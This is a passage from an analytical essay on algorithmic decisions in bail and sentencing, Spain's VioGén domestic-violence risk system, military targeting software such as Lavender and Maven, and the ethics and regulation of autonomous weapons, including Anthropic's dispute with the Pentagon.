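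A sentence is partly a punishment for what someone has already done, and a 19-year-old is not more to blame for a burglary because people his age commit more burglaries. The judges' leniency can therefore be defended, even though an analyst who counts only reoffending would record it as a series of mistakes. The score does not account for blame, and making it more accurate would not change that. The designers could add a discount for youth, but they would then be deciding how far youth excuses a crime. This defence of the judges is weaker for bail, where the defendant has not yet been convicted and the law in many places requires the judge to consider only risk.

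Judges also consider their own careers. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A low score may shield a lenient judge from some of the blame. Virginia's score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average, perhaps because judges felt safer being lenient to those who scored low. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, similarly found that in borderline bail cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common, apparently by changing the consequences judges might face for them. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large courts and also found that they used scores strategically to cope with competing pressures.

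If scores work partly as political cover, their effects will depend on local politics and may not last. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that pretrial detention fell by 8.5% after a large Texas county introduced a score overnight, but the effect disappeared within two months.

### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

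The strongest evidence on bail comes from trials of the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It combines a person's age with eight facts about his criminal history and does not use race or sex. It rates his risk of missing court and his risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation.

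*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the assessment. The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), show that judges moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 for new crime, judges released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But 28% of defendants in the group with scores were accused of a new crime before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance can easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either.

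Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the score did not distinguish well between risky and safe defendants in Dane County. The second is that the judge's bail decisions affect few defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay a small amount. The other 95% would do the same thing whatever the judge decided, so even a perfect forecast could not have prevented much crime by improving her bail decisions.

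*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point. An ordinary score estimates how likely a person is to get in trouble again if the judge releases him, but not how much bail would change that. Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released, and cash bail would cut the first man's chance to 10% but leave the second man's at 30%. They get the same score, although bail would help only in the first case. Bail may even raise the risk for some defendants. A better tool would predict what happens under each decision and take into account how bad each result would be. Imai and colleagues propose a method for judging such tools but have not built one.

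They applied the method to their own trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. The table compares these cases with 1,891 from the Dane County trial that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The percentages are calculated from the counts in the two papers.

| | Dane County | Utah |
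|---|---|---|
| Assessment recommended against simple release (cases where the judge did not see it) | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Judge demanded cash bail without seeing the assessment | 25.2% | 81.7% |
| Judge demanded cash bail after seeing the assessment | 25.6% | 76.4% |

The assessment was about equally strict in Dane County and Utah, but Utah's judges were stricter than Dane County's. Following it exactly would have made decisions harsher in Dane County and far more lenient in Utah. Utah's judges mostly ignored it. When it recommended release, they required cash bail in 80% of cases where they had not seen the recommendation and 72% where they had.

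Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the assessment to the Dane County judge did not make her decisions more accurate, and that replacing her with it would have produced more unnecessary demands for cash bail. They got a similar result when they gave the same facts to Llama3, a language model that Meta has since superseded. But whether the judge does better than the assessment depends on how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. For missed court dates, for instance, the evidence clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.6 times as bad as a mistaken release. In Utah, too, Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing judges the assessment generally became stronger as they gave more weight to the harm of cash bail. Someone who thinks a few nights in jail are acceptable for the sake of safety could therefore look at the same data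 and prefer that judges decide without the assessment.

### When judges overrule the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

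Most of these overrides did not help. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge's results with those expected from following the score and releasing the same share of defendants. By that measure, 90% of judges did worse than the score. Their discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random ones.

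The other 10% of judges beat the score. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so how often a judge overrides the score is a poor guide to their quality. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the score lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographics such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

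Even with years of data, the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show who is skilled, so a court would struggle to let only skilled judges overrule the score. It could more easily require a written reason for every override and check which reasons tend to be good.

These results don't necessarily contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the assessment, because a score can rank defendants well and still come with a bad recommendation about where to set the cutoff. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as written, so a cutoff that was too strict counted against it. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cutoff to match each judge and tested only whether the judge or the score ranked defendants better. Another difference is that local officials had developed and checked the city's score on local defendants.

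Other estimates of judges' skill are less negative. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Ashesh Rambachan, in a study of New York City, found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is compatible with the 90% figure, because 20% is a minimum and it concerns how judges use facts about the defendant rather than whether they beat a particular score. Still, the mid-Atlantic city's judges may not be typical.

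Scores are not very accurate either. Stevenson and Doleac found that even their own model, built under ideal conditions, explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid showed 400 people online short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted reoffending correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a widely used commercial score.

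### Two definitions of fairness

COMPAS is also the subject of the best-known argument about whether risk scores are fair. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, the score had labelled about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true of the same score, as an invented example shows.

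Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants from group A, of whom 400 will reoffend, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 will. The groups' base rates of reoffending are then 40% and 20%. The score labels each person high risk or low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, will reoffend | 360 | 120 |
| High risk, will not reoffend | 240 | 80 |
| Low risk, will reoffend | 40 | 80 |
| Low risk, will not reoffend | 360 | 720 |
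| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of low-risk people who reoffend | 10% | 10% |
| Share of people who will not reoffend but get a high-risk label | 40% | 10% |

The score is fair by the company's definition, because people with the same label are equally likely to reoffend in either group. But it is unfair by ProPublica's, because people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk if they belong to group A.

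Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 why a better designer could not avoid this. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove right, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false alarm rate, which is the last row of the table, must then equal

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

For group A, the false alarm rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, or 40%. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ unless the high-risk label is never wrong.

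The court could equalise the false alarm rates, but it would have to give up the other kind of fairness. To bring group A's rate down to 10%, it would have to remove the high-risk label from 180 of the 240 people who have it but wouldn't reoffend. Their scores don't distinguish them from the labelled people who would reoffend, so 270 future reoffenders would also move to the low-risk group. Then 36% of the people labelled low-risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 10% in group B. A judge who knew this would read the label differently depending on the defendant's group.

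Choosing between these definitions means choosing whom mistakes will harm. One argument for labels with equal meanings is that people with the same risk should get the same treatment, while one for equal false alarm rates is that harmless people in group A should not spend four times as many nights in jail because of what others in their group do. Data can show how many people each choice would hurt, but not which choice is right. The data may also be misleading, because courts record arrests and not crimes. If police patrol group A's streets more heavily, part of the difference in base rates comes from the extra patrols.

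These problems don't make judges fairer than scores. Anyone who sorts people imperfectly faces the same arithmetic, and a judge without a score makes the same trade-off without recording it. In Virginia, the racial gap in sentences widened in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because black defendants scored higher and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

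### VioGén

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to track cases of violence by men against their partners and former partners. When a woman reports a man, an officer answers a standard set of questions about the violence, any threats or weapons, the man's history and her situation. The software then rates the risk of further violence, for most of its history on five levels: negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. The rating determines how much protection she gets, from occasional phone calls to a constant guard, and the police repeat the assessment as the case develops.

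Officers may raise the rating if they think it is too low. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the computer's rating in 95% of cases. Utah's judges, by contrast, went against the bail assessment in about 52% of the cases in which they saw it.

Officers may agree with 95% of ratings because the ratings are usually sensible, so the figure alone does not prove that their control is nominal. If their skill is like that of the mid-Atlantic judges, more overrides could make things worse. But automation bias would also produce this much agreement, particularly in a busy station where raising a rating means finding someone to do the extra work. An officer's signature on every case may satisfy a legal duty of human review without showing that she considered whether the rating was right.

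The New York Times reported in July 2024 that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén had assessed the women's risk. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. One was a mother in Madrid whose husband stabbed her to death seven weeks after the police recorded her risk as low.

The ministry has changed the system several times. In 2019 it added a second scale to detect the risk of a killing, because the signs that a man will kill his partner differ somewhat from the signs that he will hit her again. In January 2025 it introduced VioGén 2, which removed the "negligible" risk level. This change is reasonable even if it doesn't improve the system's predictions. The police should not tell a woman who has just reported her husband that her risk is negligible, and an officer who reads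 that word may stop looking for danger.

### Why deaths follow low ratings

Even a good score could have produced low or negligible ratings for 55 of the 98 women, because killings are so rare and low ratings so common. In this invented example, 100,000 women are under police supervision for a year. Those with higher ratings get serious protection, which prevents half of the killings in that group.

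| Rating | Women | Killings if nobody had protection | Killings with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 85,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Medium or higher | 15,000 | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 100,000 | 23 | 16 |

Without protection, a woman in the higher group would have about a 1 in 1,070 chance of dying that year, and a woman in the lower group about 1 in 9,400. That is an almost ninefold difference in risk, which is very good for a prediction of human behaviour, and the system saves seven lives. Yet nine of the 16 women who die (56%) had a low rating, the same share as 55 out of 98.

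So many of the deaths occur in the lower-risk group because it contains so many women. Police protection makes the score look even worse, because it prevents deaths in the higher-risk group and so raises the lower-risk group's share of the deaths that still occur.

The police could extend the same protection to everyone. If it worked equally well for the other 85,000 women, it would save four or five more lives a year, or one for roughly every 19,000 women protected, compared with one for about every 2,100 in the higher-risk group. Some people would think that worth paying for, and preventing beatings would greatly strengthen their case. But with a fixed number of officers, spreading protection evenly would probably lead to more deaths, because it would take officers away from the women in most danger.

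This arithmetic means that some deaths will follow low ratings under any score, but not that a particular death was unavoidable. If an officer rushed the questions, or if a frightened woman answered them with her husband's relatives in the next room, the rating may have been wrong for reasons that somebody could have fixed, so investigators have to look at each case.

### How to tell whether the system saves lives

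The same 16 deaths would also appear if protection did nothing. In that case, there would have been nine killings in the lower group and seven in the higher one even without protection, and the rate of killings in the higher group would be only about four times that in the lower one. The ratings of women who have died therefore cannot show whether the system is saving seven lives a year or none. Finding out requires comparing similar women whom the police treated differently.

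Deaths are too rare for the cleanest comparison, a randomised trial like the one in Dane County, with officers seeing the rating in some cases and relying on their own judgement in others. Suppose the rating reduced killings from 16 to 12 a year per 100,000 women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need to follow about 1.4 million women in each group for a year. With 100,000 women under supervision at a time, the trial would take more than 27 years.

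Further violence short of killing is much more common. According to the New York Times, about 14% of women with a low rating reported that the man had harmed them again. A trial could detect a fall from 14% to 12% with about 4,400 women in each group, which Spain could recruit quickly. But women who see the police more often may also report more of what happens to them. Researchers could partly correct for this by interviewing women in both groups and using hospital records.

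Many people would object to withholding the rating from a woman in danger. A study could avoid this by using the method that Stevenson and Doleac used in Virginia, and compare women who score just above the line between low and medium risk with women who score just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, but the police protect the women above the line more. If those women suffer less violence afterwards, protection works, at least for women near the line.

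That would still not show whether the rating is better than an officer's judgement. To find out, officers could record their own rating before they see the computer's, and the police could protect each woman according to the higher of the two. Nobody would get less protection than she does now, and the ministry would learn how often officers reach the same rating on their own, which the 95% figure doesn't measure. Where the ratings differed, the ministry could check which had been more accurate, but it would face the same difficulty as the bail courts, because when a woman gets protection and comes to no harm, the police can't tell whether the protection worked or she was never in danger.

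## Choosing whom to kill in war

Israeli intelligence officers say their army used a program called Lavender to decide whom to kill in Gaza. It rated almost everyone there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and the officers say they usually approved the resulting targets after a check of about 20 seconds. The army denies this account.

Targeting software such as Lavender proposes targets and leaves the attack to people, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly whom it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires by remote control is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Diplomats have spent more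 than a decade negotiating over autonomous weapons, but much of the best evidence about machines and killing comes from targeting software.

### What officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said that developers had trained the AI system Lavender on data about known militants, and that it then searched most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar characteristics. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

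The officers said that before this war, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the evidence for each name.

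A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The army considered separately how many civilians the strike would kill. Two sources said in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

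Israel's army, the IDF, told the *Guardian* in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. The IDF (2024) wrote in a longer account, last updated in October 2026, that an analyst must independently examine each target and that an entry in Lavender can never be the only basis for an attack. It also wrote that a commander weighs the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

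Most of this account describes what the army's procedures require, while the six officers described what they did. Both could be accurate, since soldiers under pressure do not always follow procedures, but the officers also said that their superiors had approved the shortcut. The army's denial that it uses a system to predict who is a militant is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold, although the lecturer also said that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

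The magazine's evidence is also limited, because its sources are anonymous and disagree about some details, such as the civilian limit and how long the bombing of junior militants lasted. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, said in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that when he has only testimony he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often four or five. No outsider has been able to examine the system or its records.

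### What a 10% error rate leaves out

If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. The real number may have been much higher, because an error rate measured at one threshold is a poor guide to the names added at a lower one. B. said that on days without enough targets the army lowered the threshold, and the system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. To use an invented split, if the first 20,000 names were 90% correct, as in the sample, but the 17,000 added by lowering the threshold were only 60% correct, then 8,800 of the 37,000, or 24%, would be mistakes.

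The error rate also doesn't count the other people in a target's house. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If the army bombed ten such houses and had identified nine of the ten men correctly, it would kill nine militants and 101 civilians. Lavender would be 90% accurate, but 92% of the dead would be civilians. Better predictions could spare the tenth household, but the other 90 civilians would still die because people had decided that killing them was acceptable.

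One officer defended the quick approvals by saying that nobody has time in war to build a case against every junior militant. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while a team of 50 spending an hour on each name would need a little over four months. A more serious check was therefore possible, but it would have meant bombing far fewer people in the first weeks, and B. said his superiors were shouting for more targets.

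### Whether the approving officer decided

In Moor's narrow sense, B. decided, because he could say yes or no. In the broad sense, he decided only if he weighed the case, and a useful test is what he could have learned that would have changed his answer. He would have refused if the target had a woman's voice or if too many civilians were in the building. But he said a common error was that a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, who would have passed the check because he was also male. B.'s approval therefore added nothing to the score as evidence that the man was a militant.

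Human control here was nominal, and the evidence for this is better than in the VioGén case because the officers described how little they checked. An officer who approved every name on a list that was 90% correct would usually have been right, but he had no way to find the other 10%.

Senior commanders decided much more than he did. If the officers' account is accurate, the commanders chose who counted as a member of Hamas, where to set the threshold and how many civilians to kill for each target. These are value judgments, and the commanders made them once for thousands of people, much as the designers of the liver score did. Harari's remark that AI increasingly selects the targets is therefore only partly true of Lavender, because the software picked the names after people had decided what kind of person to look for.

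### The school in Minab

The United States relied on targeting software on an even larger scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources to propose and rank targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and American and Israeli forces together had hit 13,000 after a month.

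On the first day, two American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the investigation described a series of preventable failures: old intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

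The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, says that some of the staff expected Maven to detect out-of-date intelligence, and that work that used to take hours took minutes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

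Nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school by itself, and the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack. Former officials blame people for failing to update the data. Militaries made such mistakes long before they had this software. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had relied on outdated maps. But separating human error from machine error doesn't help much here. The school had its own website, so someone with an hour to spare would probably have found it. The software let staff plan 1,000 strikes without spending that hour checking, and they thought the software was checking for them. This is automation bias, in people who may never have questioned the software's output because they did not check the targets themselves.

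Software might also help prevent such errors. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some.

It is less clear how much weapons now do without approval. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* quotes Reuters as reporting concern about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. However, public information often does not show how involved people were in a particular attack. A Ukrainian drone maker told Military Times that automatic targeting still detects fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

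### The argument from dignity

Better data and slower planning might have saved the school. Some philosophers and lawyers object to machines choosing whom to kill even when the machines choose accurately, and hold that killing is a non-delegable decision. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that taking a life lawfully requires a human being to consider whether it is justified. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a person should have to take on the moral cost of each death, and called for a moratorium. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), argued that soldiers owe even their enemies a kind of respect, which they deny them by leaving a machine to kill them. These arguments differ, but they share roughly this structure:

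1. It is wrong to kill a person in war unless somebody has considered whether to take that life.
2. Only a being that can grasp the worth of a life can consider this.
3. Machines cannot grasp it.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, nobody except the machine considers whether he should die.

It follows that killing people with autonomous weapons is wrong, however accurate they are.

A common reply is that bombs and mines don't grasp anything either. A bomb does not choose its victims, so this reply does not affect premises 2 and 3, but it does challenge premise 1. An artillery crew that shells a trench has not considered any of the men in it individually, and few people think that this alone makes shelling wrong. Defenders of premise 1 can weaken it to require only that somebody consider each attack, including who is likely to be there and whether the reason is good enough. The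 artillery crew can do that, but a soldier who lays a mine cannot, because he has no idea who will step on it in five years. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, although mainly because they maim civilians, so the comparison with mines does little to defend autonomous weapons.

An incident in the Spanish Civil War helps explain Premise 2. George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't fire, because the man suddenly looked to him like a fellow creature and not a Fascist. The soldier was a lawful target, and a machine that applied the laws of war perfectly could have shot him. A programmer could add an exception for men holding up their trousers, but Orwell wasn't following a written rule. But many soldiers kill out of rage or panic without thinking about the worth of a life. Premise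 2 requires only that the killer be capable of thinking about it, which does little for a victim whose killer doesn't.

Premise 3 is probably true today but may not stay true. If grasping the worth of a life requires feeling something, Harari's observation that there is no evidence of feeling in AIs supports the premise. If it requires only giving the right weight to the right reasons, whether a machine can do it is an empirical question, and Moor would have advised against declaring the answer in advance. The case for a permanent ban would therefore have to assume that grasping the worth of a life requires feeling.

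Whether premise 4 is true depends on how the weapon is used. An officer who activates one for ten minutes over a battlefield with no civilians has considered the attack about as well as the artillery crew did, but an officer who releases one over a city for a week has not. Human approval doesn't guarantee consideration either. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, a person approved each strike, but for most of the men on the list, nobody considered whether they should die. The dignity argument then applies to that practice as much as to an autonomous weapon, and a law that forbids only autonomous weapons would miss much of what the argument covers.

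Another reply is that killing a person violates his dignity whether a human or a machine makes the decision. A family whose house is bombed is no better off if a human chose the target. Sparrow could answer that people can be disrespected without knowing it, and that this matters most for soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill, because respect is nearly all the enemy still owes them. That answer makes it plausible that letting a machine decide adds a wrong, but it doesn't show that the added wrong is large compared with the death.

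### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

If machines would spare lives, it matters how serious that wrong is. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that they could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and since it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. B. made a similar point about Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

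Suppose that Arkin is right, and that in some war human soldiers would kill 100 civilians and machines 70. A villager who didn't know whether she would be among the dead would surely prefer the machines. Someone who still wants to forbid the machines has to believe that a human being's attention to the decision matters more than 30 lives. Few people would accept this, so the dignity argument seems too weak to support an absolute ban, though it gives a reason to prefer human decisions when the numbers are close or unknown.

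It is not yet known whether AI reduces civilian harm in war, and the available evidence is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced an early version of Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and the analysis found no evidence that AI had reduced it. It can't show that AI caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes AI aided, and the Trump administration had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year. The analysis also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A helicopter attack on the vehicle killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim.

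Arkin also compares the same war fought by people and by machines, but making targeting easier changes how many people an army tries to kill. Suppose careful officers can build cases against 1,000 men and get 5% wrong, while software marks 37,000 and gets 2.5% wrong. The software has half the error rate, but it marks 925 innocent men, compared with the officers' 50. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

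B. also said that the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier. An army that removes anger from the decision to kill may also remove reluctance. Arkin's hope is still reasonable for a machine designed to hold fire. A government that took that hope seriously would count civilian deaths per campaign rather than errors per target.

### Who answers for the deaths

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and they cannot control what it does after it has learned from experience. The commander cannot predict or control its choice either, so it seems unfair to blame him. The machine cannot suffer punishment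 in any meaningful way. If it is unfair to hold any of them responsible, nobody should use the weapon. This argument, unlike the previous one, does not depend on what a machine can grasp. Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to kill but not fully responsible for it.

The best reply is that the commander is responsible for using the weapon, even if he could not foresee a particular death, because people are responsible for the risks they choose to take. A gunner cannot predict exactly where each shell will land, but he knows how widely they scatter, and he is to blame if he fires them next to a hospital. In Lavender's case, according to the officers, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and went ahead anyway, so the commanders who approved that can't claim the errors were unexpected.

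So Sparrow's responsibility gap is narrower than he thought. It remains for weapons whose behaviour nobody has been able to measure, and a commander who uses such a weapon is at fault for using it at all.

Responsibility in principle is of little use if nobody enforces it. The IDF stresses that the analysts who identify targets are not the commanders who approve strikes. Separating these roles can catch mistakes, but each group may also assume that the other has checked. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the disaster in Minab came from an accumulation of smaller decisions. That is probably accurate, but it also makes it easier for everyone who made one of those decisions to avoid blame. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, but the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. No autonomous weapon was involved,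 so this gap in responsibility came from the workings of a large organisation.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so armies that use them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Since 2014, countries have discussed whether to add specific rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers.

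A conference on that treaty ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

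The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others. The first prohibition would cover the cases where Sparrow's responsibility gap is real, and the second would address the dignity argument. Neither would cover Lavender or Maven as their users describe them, because a person approves the attack.

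### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States has never banned autonomous weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and added senior reviews for some systems. It did not require a person to approve each attack. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgment have not passed.

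With so few legal limits, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over what their contract should allow. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes that label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

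On 27 August a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the company might design Claude to refuse military tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its work despite the California ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November,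 according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Anthropic's stated reason was that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports. This argument could stop applying as models improve, but the dignity argument would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. The Pentagon's case was about who has the power to decide, and it has some force because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. It would be stronger if the government had passed a law on autonomous weapons, because "any lawful purpose" allows a great deal when hardly any law deals with them specifically.

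The dispute was also about using AI in weapons that fire without human approval, which was still mostly hypothetical. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military was using Claude at the time to support its bombing of Iran, with people approving the targets.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

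No written statement confirmed this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* includes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control" without mentioning military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

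Even if both presidents meant exactly what Bessent said, the standard is very low. A general who orders an invasion and leaves every later choice of target to machines would meet it, as would an officer who spends 20 seconds listening for a man's voice.

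## Choosing whom to marry

Harari thinks an algorithm that helps a woman choose a husband will know her better than she knows herself. This is premise 2 of his argument, and marriage is his favourite example of it. Software has become fairly good at describing individuals, but it is much worse at predicting how two people will get on.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

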